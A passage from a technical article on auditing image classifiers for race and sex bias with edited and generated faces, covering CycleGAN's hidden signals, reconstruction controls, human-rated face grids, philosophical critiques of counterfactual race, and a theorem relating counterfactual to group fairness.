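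In the third task, the one closest to a real decision, the model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Each of the 80 portraits for an occupation appears with each of 50 biographies, making 24,000 cases in total. Chen and colleagues report results for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini. The gaps were largest for chief executives, and some models recommended much less for non-white candidates. Across all occupations, the effect of race was statistically significant for Llama ($p < 0.001$) but not for GPT-5 (0.055) or Gemini (0.470), and the effect of sex was not significant for any of them. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in these totals. Gemini, for instance, showed significant racial differences for cooks, nurses and teachers.

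The results may also depend on the editor. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of the photographs with OpenAI's gpt-5-image and repeated the second task. In GPT-5's salary answers, the gap between the sexes had the same direction with both editors in every occupation. In Gemini's and Qwen's answers, the direction matched in only half of the occupations, as expected by chance. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the general pattern survives a change of editor is fair for the existence of gaps, but the direction of those gaps is much less certain.

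Small changes unrelated to race or sex also affect the answers. Mirroring the images changed about 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers, so a changed answer on a single edited face is weak evidence of bias.

### Faces generated from scratch

FOCUS starts from real photographs, but Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) generated the original faces too in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*. They prompted a diffusion model with the names of 800 celebrities, 100 from each of eight groups defined by race and sex, to make 4,800 faces. They then used a second method to edit each face in 19 ways, such as adding glasses or a beard. Automatic filters removed distorted images and those in which the wrong traits had changed, leaving 15,542 of the 91,200 edits.

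The edits don't change race or sex, so no pair of images differs only in those attributes. The dataset shows whether other edits affect a model's output differently across groups. Adding sunglasses raised the "sunglass" score of an image model in Instagram's app by 0.68 for East Asian men but only 0.39 for Black women. The editor may have drawn more obvious sunglasses on some groups than on others, which would also produce a difference in scores.

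The filters are useful with any generator. In a follow-up, *Counterface*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) had 26,733 pairs of images that showed the requested change without visible flaws. They rejected more than half because another trait had also changed, and kept 11,821. They then tested six face recognition systems with and without this last filter. Without it, the systems more often failed to match the two images in a pair for most combinations of trait and group, so the extra changes made the systems look less reliable than they were.

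Filtering can itself make groups less comparable. All the face-mask edits checked for Indian women passed, but only about 6% of those for Indian men did, and the few that passed may not be typical. A majority of raters also agreed with the filters on only 63% of the accepted pairs they saw.

### Which of CycleGAN's faults remain

CycleGAN copies every difference between its two sets of photographs, and the four designs reduce this fault in different ways. Denton and colleagues balanced two traits before finding their directions. Joo and Kärkkäinen fixed the traits they had labels for and masked everything outside the facial skin. ImageCFGen keeps or updates labelled traits according to the graph, and Nano Banana Pro relies on the wording of the instruction. Only Joo and Kärkkäinen's mask protects traits that nobody has named, and it works only outside the facial skin.

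The designs differ more on whether each face gets the right counterpart. Moving along a direction adds the same vector to every code, so it can't arbitrarily exchange features between people. FaderNetwork can, in principle. In the example with single brightness values, where A is {0.2, 0.3, 0.4} and B is {0.6, 0.7, 0.8}, suppose the encoder turns a value $x$ from A into $x - 0.3$ and a value $y$ from B into $0.7 - y$. Both sets then have the codes −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the code doesn't show which set a value came from. The decoder can reproduce every value by adding the code to 0.3 for A and subtracting it from 0.7 for B. But if the auditor switches the attribute from A to B, 0.2 becomes 0.8, which is the same wrong pairing that CycleGAN allows.

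ImageCFGen has the same weakness with anything its labels don't describe. An auditor using a commercial editor doesn't know what rule the editor learned, and can only compare it with other editors.

All four designs can still cause identity leakage, and none of these audits used a face recognition network to check for it. Denton and colleagues edited faces of people who don't exist, so their smile test only requires the expression to stay the same. The mask in *Gender Slopes* preserves the hair and the outline of the head but not the facial features.

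None of the designs separates albedo from lighting, so a change in skin colour may include a change in apparent lighting. The mask at least keeps the brightness of the background constant. The instruction for FOCUS was to keep the lighting and shadows the same, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the light on the face had changed.

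## How to separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of editing

Only the edited face has been through a generator, so $M$'s output may differ from its output on the original photograph even if the sensitive attribute has no effect. The generator may, for example, smooth the skin or leave a pattern too faint to see. CycleGAN's training encourages such patterns because they help $F$ recover the original image.

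### Traces that viewers don't see

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs (set A) and 1,000 maps (set B). The generator $G$ turns a photograph into a map, and $F$ turns the map back into a photograph. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was solid grey on the map, yet the reconstruction had the dots in the right places. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result. $F$ could not have recovered such details from the visible map alone, because a huge number of photographs with different roofs and trees fit the same map.

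When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of a generated map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked uniform. They then added random noise to the map before $F$ translated it back. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. CycleGAN had therefore stored most of the information about the photograph in a weak *high-frequency* signal, which varies from pixel to pixel.

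They also pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $F$'s output contained both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree's location, so an auditor can't assume that an edit leaves traces only inside the edited region.

Chu and colleagues compare the hidden signal to an *adversarial example*, an image with a tiny alteration designed to change a network's output. They could make $F$ produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern needed became weaker during training. They studied only CycleGAN's own networks, so their experiments don't show that a separate classifier $M$ would respond to the traces. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this a real risk, because research on adversarial examples has shown that subtle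 artefacts can affect classifiers.

### Hidden detail in edited faces

Face editors trained with a cycle-consistency loss do the same thing. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN to add glasses to a face, and the wrinkles and moles disappeared. When StarGAN removed the glasses, nearly all the wrinkles and moles came back. When the second edit was meant to change something else, StarGAN still tended to return the original face.

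StarGAN takes the requested attributes as an input, so Gao and colleagues could also request no change. The correct output of this *null edit* is the original image, so any difference is an effect of editing. The null edit visibly altered the face, especially the hair and wrinkles, but a second null edit restored the original almost perfectly.

Gao and colleagues tried several ways to stop the generator from hiding a signal in the edited faces. Penalising any difference between a face and its null edit removes the signal, but it also makes the editor leave faces unchanged when asked to change them. STGAN, the editor that Cheong and colleagues used to lighten skin, has a penalty of this kind. Gao and colleagues also altered the edited faces during training, before the generator changed them back. Mirroring, recolouring, rotating or shifting the faces did not stop the hiding. Adding random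 noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces were of poor quality.

HifaFace, an editor by Gao and colleagues, passes the photograph's fine detail directly to the last layers of the generator, so there is less need to hide it. A second discriminator checks only fine detail. They measured the hidden signal as the average pixel difference between the first and second null edit. It was 0.021 for HifaFace, 0.049 without the direct path and 0.057 without the extra discriminator. The measure isn't a reliable test of quality, though. An older editor, RelGAN, scored 0.024, but they found that it lost a lot of detail.

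Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, instead used a frequency filter to train CycleGANs that turn drawings of cell nuclei into microscope images. Without the filter, in one extreme case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but $F$ recovered the whole drawing almost perfectly. The filter splits a generated image into coarse and fine wave patterns, removes the finest half, and passes the rest to $F$ for the cycle-consistency loss. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image. After training with the filter, the reconstructed drawings closely matched the nuclei visible in the generated images.

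To measure the benefit, Utz and colleagues trained a separate network to find nuclei using the generated images and reconstructed drawings, then tested it on real images. The table gives its F1 score, in percent, for the more varied of two datasets. F1 penalises both missed and false detections, and the strict criterion requires a closer match to the true outline.

| CycleGAN training | Loose criterion | Strict criterion |
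|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Random noise added | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |

Even with the filter, the translation itself was not accurate, since the generated images still differed from the original drawings. The filter may also suit faces less well, because $F$ can recover the outline of a nucleus without fine detail but needs that detail to recover wrinkles and moles. With the filter in place, the cycle-consistency loss would no longer reward $G$ for keeping them.

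A test that compares a real photograph with its translation therefore measures $M$'s response to the attribute, lost detail and hidden signals together. If an age classifier gives a lower age because the translation removed wrinkles, the auditor may attribute the change to race. One quick check is to save the original and the translation with the same JPEG compression and run $M$ again. If the flip rate falls although the images look the same as before, faint traces probably caused some of the flips. This check can't detect the effect of missing wrinkles, since compression doesn't restore them.

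### Comparing generated images with each other

An auditor can avoid comparing edited images with real photographs by using only generated images. Chen and colleagues did this in FOCUS, which leaves out the 48 source photographs, so every image in a comparison has been through the same editor. But the amount of editing can still differ. If the source shows a white man, the Black female version needs much more change than the white male version, so traces of editing may be stronger in some groups than in others.

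Another option is a *reconstruction control*, a comparison image that has been through the generator without a net change of the sensitive attribute. The idea has a formal basis in the theory of counterfactuals. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives two relevant requirements from it. *Composition* means that setting an attribute to the value it already has should change nothing, and *reversibility* means that undoing a change should restore the original. Write $T(x, s, s')$ for an editor that changes the attribute of face $x$ from $s$ to $s'$. The errors, as defined in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), are

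$$\text{Comp} = \|x - T(x, s, s)\|_1, \qquad \text{Rev} = \|x - T(T(x, s, s'), s', s)\|_1$$

An editor that copied its input would score perfectly on both measures. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) therefore treats such measures as necessary but not sufficient, and it repeats the null edit several times to make small errors visible. A copy would fail a third requirement, *effectiveness*, which is that the attribute actually changes. Passing all three still doesn't prove that an edit is right. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) acknowledges that no definitive measure exists for real images whose true counterfactual is unknown.

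CycleGAN has no setting for a null edit, because $G$ always translates. The usual control is the reconstruction $F(G(x))$, which returns the face to set A. If $M$'s output differs between $x$ and $F(G(x))$, the editing is probably the cause, since both images should show the same race.

This control is weak because hidden signals make the reconstruction too good. $F$ can use them to restore wrinkles that are missing from $G(x)$, as StarGAN did when it removed the glasses. The age classifier would then be right about the reconstruction and wrong about the translation, so the auditor would underestimate the effect of editing. The control also has the opposite bias, towards overestimating the effect, because the reconstruction has been through two networks and the translation through only one.

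An auditor can test for hidden signals by adding slight noise to $G(x)$ before $F$ translates it back. If the wrinkles disappear, the reconstruction depended on a hidden signal. The noisy reconstruction isn't a better control, though, because $F$ can turn tiny changes in its input into large errors. If training included the original identity-mapping loss, $F(x)$ can also serve as a control. That loss trains $F$ to leave faces from A unchanged, so $F(x)$ has passed through one network without relying on a hidden copy of $x$. But $F$ may leave weaker traces on a face it hardly changes than $G$ does on a face it translates.

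### Subtracting the effect of editing

Suppose an auditor translates 1,000 faces, and $M$'s output changes for 120 of the translations and 70 of the reconstructions. The flip rates are 12% and 7%, so the attribute's estimated effect is the difference, 5 percentage points.

The subtraction is valid only if the two effects add and if editing affects translations and reconstructions equally. With yes-or-no answers, the effects can also cancel, for example if lost detail changes an answer to "no" and the new attribute changes it back to "yes". Suppose editing reverses 7% of the answers, the attribute independently reverses a share $a$, and two reversals cancel. Then

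$$0.12 = a + 0.07 - 2 \times 0.07\,a$$

and $a$ is 5.8% rather than 5%.

The effects may not be independent either, so the auditor should also compare $G(x)$ directly with $F(G(x))$. $M$ classifies these two images differently for 50 faces if all 70 that flipped after reconstruction are among the 120 that flipped after translation, and for 190 faces if none are. The excess is 5 points in both cases, but the two classifications differ almost four times as often in the second.

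The direction of the flips matters too. If 70 of the 120 flips after translation go from "not smiling" to "smiling" and 50 go the other way, the share of faces labelled as smiling rises by only 2 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, because a gap of 20 or more would occur about 8% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The auditor should then subtract the net shift for the reconstructions. If 40 of them gain the label and 30 lose it, a net effect of 1 percentage point remains.

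The lighting-only edits described earlier work in the same way for one particular confounder. For other edits, an auditor can try to measure the damage directly. Xu did this for body width, by making the torso up to 20% narrower or wider in 54 generated pictures of people. Three of the four image scorers gave their highest scores to the unedited pictures. Xu then fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{width} + \gamma \cdot \text{distortion}$$

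where distortion is the furthest that the edit moved any pixel sideways, as a share of the image's width. More distortion went with lower scores for all four scorers, while width had a clear effect of its own for only one.

These results suggest that the scorers penalise distortion and mostly ignore body width. But Xu's measure of width hardly responded to the edits, so the model had little chance of detecting an effect of width. Xu therefore doesn't claim to have measured bias about body type, and proposes three conditions for tests of this kind. An auditor must be able to change the attribute without altering the composition, make the change reversibly and with few artefacts, and measure the result on a continuous scale. Skin lightness meets all three conditions, but body width meets none. A translator that changes apparent race must also change the shape of the facial features, so it would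 probably fail at least one condition.

### Discarding bad edits

Subtraction works better after the worst edits are removed. Ramesh and colleagues reject flawed images, images with unrequested changes, and edited faces that no longer show the same person. The choice of who or what makes these judgments can determine the result.

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out which parts of an image a classifier uses to tell two classes apart. One of their datasets shows fruit-fly synapses that release different neurotransmitters, which human experts can't distinguish by eye. They translated each image into another class with CycleGAN and kept the pair only if the same classifier gave the new class a score of at least 0.8. They then copied parts of the original into the translation to see which of them changed the classifier's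 prediction back.

This filter suits their purpose because they wanted to explain why answers changed, not count how often they did. But they warn that keeping only successful translations may bias the results, since GANs sometimes reproduce only part of the variety in a class.

In an audit, filtering the image pairs with $M$ would fix the result in advance. Suppose $M$ is a smile detector and the auditor wants to discard faces whose expression has changed. If the auditor uses $M$ to detect those changes, every flip counts as a bad edit. In the example with 1,000 faces, the filter would remove all 120 flips and leave 880 pairs with a flip rate of zero. Keeping only the flips would give a rate of 100%. A separate classifier avoids these extremes, but if it was trained on the same photographs as $M$, it may make the same mistakes and discard the pairs that would reveal them. For the same reason,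 an audit of a face recognition network should use a different network to check identity.

Human judges don't share $M$'s training. The five people who checked the pairs for *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* used a list of ten features, such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, and accepted a pair if it got at least three votes. Besides the 230 celebrity pairs mentioned earlier, they accepted 144 of 632 pairs from a second collection, LFW. Five other people then checked the accepted pairs. By majority vote, apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the celebrity pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling had each stayed the same in 96.0% of the celebrity pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs.

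The second panel didn't assess age or identity. The list of features also includes make-up, because the editor tended to remove it from feminine faces and the researchers didn't want to reject pairs for that reason alone. Accepted pairs can therefore differ in make-up, and a classifier that responds to make-up would appear to respond to sex. The filter also rejected more than two-thirds of the pairs in each collection, so the remaining pairs may come from faces that are unusually easy to edit.

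### Rating every face in a grid

Balakrishnan and colleagues accepted that edits can go wrong, so they asked people to rate what each image showed and analysed those ratings instead of the attributes they had requested.

One study had people rate 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2 and used the ratings to find a direction in the generator's code for each trait. Moving in the direction of shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted each direction so that a step along it leaves the predicted ratings of the other traits unchanged. Suppose predicted hair length rises fastest along (1, 0) and predicted femininity along (0.6, 0.8). A step of (1, 0) then raises femininity by 0.6. The adjusted direction for hair length is (0.8, −0.6), and a step along it raises hair length by 0.8 and changes femininity by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

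They then made 1,000 grids of eight faces, which they call *transects*. Each grid combines light and dark skin, short and medium-length hair, and male and female appearance. Five people rated every image for sex, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. These images and the first 5,000 faces required 520,000 ratings in total. The ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or a little over $6,000 altogether, and took about ten hours to collect. The researchers removed images that looked fake or were ambiguous in sex, skin colour or hair length, which reduced the 8,000 images to 5,713. For the comparison with the parliament portraits, they also removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335.

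They trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace. On their copy of the parliament portraits, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on other groups, as the commercial classifiers had in *Gender Shades*. On the grids, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Among faces of the same sex and hair length, skin tone made no consistent difference.

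To adjust for the remaining differences between images, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ that a classifier gets a face wrong:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

Each $z_j$ is 1 if people judged the face to have trait $j$, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of that trait with the others held constant. Facial hair, sex, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

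Balakrishnan and colleagues think the two methods conflict because hair length is linked to skin colour in the portraits, a link Muthukumar and colleagues had also noticed. The portrait results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training photographs, whereas the grid results suggest adding long-haired men, short-haired women, and children and teenagers.

The researchers discovered a weakness in the skin colour result after collecting the ratings. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated, so the regression could not adjust for them. If earrings make the classifiers more likely to label a face as female, they made dark-skinned women easier to classify, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. Giving men longer hair often added a beard, which probably explains why hair length hardly affected the errors for men. People had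 rated beards, so the regression could at least partly adjust for them.

The regression also assumes that each trait has a separate effect, although some traits interacted in the data. The study tested only two research classifiers, so it doesn't rule out that skin colour affected the results of the commercial services in *Gender Shades*.

### Asking people whether two faces match

Face verification needs a different kind of rating, because a generated face has no real identity to check a match against. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used the consensus of human viewers instead.

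From 1,000 random faces made by the generator EG3D, the researchers chose 100 that were realistic and varied in shape. They edited each one into six versions (White, Black and East Asian men and women), then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 faces to get 17 images of each, or 10,200 in total. They combined these images into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people of the same race and sex.

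Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", giving 432,000 ratings. Another 123,000 ratings described single images, such as how old or how artificial a face looked. For each pair, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. On a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (different), they counted a pair as the same person if its average was at most 0.3. Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 led to the same general results. They left out pairs with very artificial faces, leaving 11,682 and 35,406 pairs.

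Liang and colleagues tested three public recognition networks and plotted false matches against false non-matches for each group. One network was trained with the SphereFace loss on VGGFace2, and the other two with ArcFace on larger collections, MS1MV3 and Glint360k. All three had the lowest error rates overall on White men and women. The table summarises the other differences they report.

| Trait that varies within pairs | Differences between groups |
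|---|---|
| Pose | Clear racial differences in all three networks; the Glint360k network did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Fairly similar results across groups, but the MS1MV3 network did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three networks did best on White men |
| Age | All three did worst on Black men; the SphereFace network did clearly better on White faces |

Differences between men and women were less consistent. The networks were also much worse at telling apart two strangers of the same race and sex, which supports the concern that face embeddings encode both.

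Human ratings of same-person and different-person pairs were similar across groups. This suggests that the generator did not change the identity of Black faces more than that of White faces when it turned the head. If it had, the networks would have been right to reject more pairs of Black faces. But people are usually better at recognising faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. The raters may also have relied on hairstyles, which were often nearly identical in images made from the same face, although the trends were similar when the researchers removed the hair. The researchers did not check how the same raters would judge photographs of real people.

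The method still relies on a classifier for the labels used to find the directions for race and sex. Balakrishnan and colleagues had mostly avoided this because a classifier's biases can carry over into the edits. The method also uses a separate network to change the lighting, and nobody rated the result. If that network handles dark skin less well than light skin, some of the differences in the lighting test come from the editing.

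### What a test should report

A report on a test with edited faces should include:

- the generator, its training photographs and its losses, including the exact form of any identity-mapping loss
- the number of flips in each direction, for the translations and for a reconstruction control
- the number of faces on which $M$ gives the translation and the reconstruction different answers
- how many edits were discarded in each group, and who or what judged them
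- ratings by people, or by a model independent of $M$, of whether the attribute changed and whether identity, expression, age and lighting stayed the same
- the number of original faces, with a margin of error that treats all versions of one face as related
- whether the result holds with a second generator

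## What it means to change only sex or race, and what passing the test shows

Raters can judge whether an edit went wrong only after someone has decided what it was supposed to change. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a beard, a square jaw, short hair and no make-up, and the auditor wants a female version. The edit should presumably remove the beard and narrow the jaw, but it is less clear whether it should also lengthen the hair or add make-up.

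These features are connected with sex in different ways. Hormones cause beards and, on average, heavier jaws. Hair length and make-up mostly follow custom, which varies between countries and decades. Other differences exist only in a particular collection of photographs. For example, the women in it may be younger than the men only because of whose pictures the collectors chose. The test therefore changes depending on which features are altered along with sex and which are held fixed.

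| What the edit changes | What it means if $M$'s answer stays the same |
|---|---|
| Beard and jaw | $M$ does not respond to these bodily signs of sex |
| Beard, jaw, hair length and make-up | $M$ does not respond to the usual appearance of men and women, unless several effects cancel |
| Everything that differs between two sets of photographs | $M$ ignores all the differences, including any it ought to notice |

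A labeller that tags every long-haired person as a nurse passes the narrowest test, which leaves hair unchanged, but fails one that also changes hair. An accurate age estimator passes both, but fails if the edit copies an age difference between the two sets of training photos. CycleGAN's training favours the broadest edit, while the mask in *Gender Slopes* enforces a narrow one. For race, an auditor similarly has to decide whether the edit should change skin colour, braids and picture quality.

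Drawing a causal graph still requires deciding what "sex" means. Being raised as a girl is one cause of having long hair, so an arrow from sex to hair length is defensible. But if "sex" means the beard and jaw, the arrow makes no sense, because having a beard doesn't cause short hair.

### Whether sex or race can change alone

American courts have asked a similar question about employers. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a ruling in which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to define discrimination. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper.

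Her objection is about what race is, not whether changing it is practical. She starts from the view, common among social scientists, that slavery, segregation and immigration law turned certain physical features into markers of social position. On this view, race consists of those social relations and meanings, and skin colour is only one of the markers. An experimenter who wants two people identical in everything but race has to remove everything the markers stand for, which leaves only the markers. But skin colour without its social meaning would be like freckles. An employer who disliked freckles would be irrational, but society would have no special reason to outlaw the preference. The experiment would therefore remove what makes racial discrimination a distinct wrong.

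Keeping other features the same doesn't keep their meaning the same. An employer may value the same high school diploma differently on a Black and a white applicant's CV, because segregation has made schools unequal. Kohler-Hausmann also imagines a man and a woman applying for a job with identical CVs and wearing identical skirts. The skirt means something different on each of them, so they are not the same candidate with only the sex changed.

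Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal graphs. An arrow in such a graph connects two things that could exist independently. The graphs also assume *modularity*, which means that changing one connection leaves the others intact. They argue that some features are part of what a category is, rather than effects of belonging to it. For example, attending Sunday Mass is part of what it means to be Catholic. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

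They make the same claim about sex, arguing that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people treat some subjects and careers as less suitable for her. By the same reasoning, long hair and make-up may be part of the social category that a face edit is meant to change. If so, an auditor who feminises a man's face but keeps his haircut and suit has changed only part of the category.

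Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that researchers who change race in a model rarely say what they take race to be. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social structure, nobody can change it in one person and leave everything else the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that perhaps only the discredited view of race as biological fits the method.

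Their other argument is that there are many ways to rank worlds by similarity, and these can give contradictory answers. This matters because, to decide whether a woman called Nora would have got a university place had she not been Latina, we have to imagine a world that is otherwise as similar as possible to ours. The same problem arises with the bearded man, whose closest female counterpart might have short or long hair.

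### The reply that a model responds only to the image

Statisticians answer by experimenting on the decision-maker instead of the applicant. They vary the race that the decision-maker perceives, so the applicant's life story no longer matters. Kusner and colleagues defend counterfactual fairness in a similar way. Kohler-Hausmann sets out the statisticians' answer in detail before rejecting it.

This reply is more convincing for an image classifier than for an employer. A classifier $M$ receives only an array of pixels, and the auditor controls every one of them. Whether $M(x)$ equals $M(x')$ is a fact about the software that doesn't depend on what race and sex are. The auditor doesn't have to claim that the bearded man would have had this face or haircut if he had been born a girl, or believe that race is skin colour in order to edit skin colour.

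Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that we can't say what perceiving race is until we have said what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which names common among Black Americans led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. If such beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who holds income and criminal record fixed removes part of the perception under study. There may be good reasons to do that, for example if applicants with equal records deserve equal treatment, but deciding who deserves what is a moral judgement that researchers can't derive from the statistics.

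Experiments can still be useful despite these criticisms. Two of the critics, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, accept that researchers can test for discrimination empirically if they state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires. Kohler-Hausmann regards studies with matched job applicants as valuable evidence, and thinks they persuade us because we already believe those applicants should get the same response.

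An auditor can test part of the objection on an image model. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes a proposal to treat race as a cluster of components and to vary them, much as a face editor can vary skin, hair and features separately. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the components keep their effects when someone changes them one at a time. Suppose a labeller scores "executive" at 0.8 for a masculine face above a suit and 0.6 for a feminine one, but 0.2 for either face above an apron. The face makes a difference of 0.2 with the suit and none with the apron, so there is no single effect of sex to report. An auditor who varies both the face and the clothing, as Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair and skin, can report every combination.

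An auditor can't learn from an experiment which combinations of features ought to get the same answer. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with braids but ignores skin colour. It would pass a test that edits only skin. To call it racially fair because it passed, the auditor has to assume that braids have nothing to do with race, which the critics dispute. The reply therefore supports only the claim that a certain change in the picture changes the output. Calling that change "race" or "sex" takes further argument, as does calling the model fair when the output stays the same.

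### Pairs that change the face but not the hair

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, which Jung, Yu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, defines a counterfactual image as one in which the sensitive attribute has changed and every attribute it does not cause has stayed the same. For sex, they count beards and hairlines as part of the attribute, so these may change, but they treat hair length as merely correlated with sex, so it should stay the same.

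They edited photographs from CelebA and LFW with the editor InstructPix2Pix, using the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The 720 CelebA pairs and 632 LFW pairs had equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers with and without the feature being detected.

Jung and colleagues compiled 20 candidates for the raters' list of features with GPT-4o's help, then chose nine signs of sex with advice from fairness experts: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, fullness of the lips and hairline. The tenth feature is make-up, which they acknowledge isn't a sex characteristic. The pairs therefore follow the definition more strictly for hair length than for make-up.

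In CelebA, the raters rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman, so about two-thirds of the 230 accepted pairs start from a woman. The flip rate for CelebA therefore mostly reflects edits that make a woman's face masculine.

### Why a model can pass and still treat groups unequally

Jung and colleagues measure group fairness by *equalised odds*, which requires that men and women with the same true answer get each prediction equally often. Their gap is the largest difference between the sexes in any of these rates. They proved a limit on the gap for a classifier that passes the counterfactual test perfectly. Let $R$ be the classifier's answer, $S$ the person's sex and $L$ the true hair colour. Write $c$ for what the image shows of hair colour and $h$ for what it shows of hair length. Then

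$$\big|P(R = r \mid S = 0, L = l) - P(R = r \mid S = 1, L = l)\big| \le \sum_{c} P(c \mid L = l)\, \max_{h, h'} \big|P(R = r \mid c, h) - P(R = r \mid c, h')\big|$$

The left side is the difference between the sexes. The right side is the most that changing hair length could alter the answer, averaged over the ways hair of that colour can look.

The proof begins with a classifier that passes the test. Such a classifier ignores the bodily signs of sex, so its answer depends only on $c$ and $h$. Assuming blond hair looks equally blond on men and women, the groups differ only in their mix of hair lengths. Each group's rate is an average over hair lengths, so the gap between the two groups' rates can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest rates at individual hair lengths.

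For example, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair, and that 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair. It recognises

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

of the women and

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.45$$

of the men. The gap is 35 points, although changing the face alone never changes an answer. The theorem's limit is 50 points. If men and women had the same mix of hair lengths, the limit would still be 50 but the gap would be zero. So the theorem identifies where a gap can come from, without implying that there is one.

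The theorem also requires that sex does not cause hair length. An auditor who thinks that changing sex includes changing the hair would use a different edit, and the classifier in the example would fail the test. Earlier studies of tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness leads to group fairness. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning of "sex", which in a table is a recorded fact that comes before everything correlated with it, but in a photograph is a set of visible traits. Their result and the philosophers' objection both arise because the test treats part of a group's usual appearance as separate from the attribute, which lets a model use that part to treat the group differently and still pass.

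### How far the experiments support the theorem

The table compares classifiers trained in six ways. *Counterfactual pairing* penalises different responses to the two images in a pair. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations, such as blond men. MFD trains the network to have similar internal features for both sexes. The last row is Jung and colleagues' proposed remedy. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

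| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| MFD | 94.37 | 4.61 | 19.00 | 90.47 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
| MFD with edited copies | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 89.90 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
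| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

Counterfactual pairing removed three-quarters of the flips on CelebA and half of those on LFW, but neither gap shrank. It is less certain that the gaps grew, because the CelebA gap increased by 3.91 points, less than its standard deviation of 5.57 points between runs of ordinary training.

The classifier also made many errors on CelebA despite its low flip rate. After counterfactual pairing, it was right about hair colour on only 75.21% of the edited faces. Because it changed its answer on so few pairs, it must have been wrong about roughly a quarter of the originals too, provided the edits kept the hair colour. Its 94.10% accuracy was measured on the full test set, where blond men are rare.

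For the hair-length test reported earlier, Jung and colleagues hand-painted strokes on 160 photographs to mark where hair should appear or disappear, and an image editor turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. They suggest that counterfactual pairing led to more flips in this test because networks rely on easy clues, and the network trained with pairing could no longer use the face. The study has no reconstruction control, so some of the flips may instead be responses to traces left by the editor.

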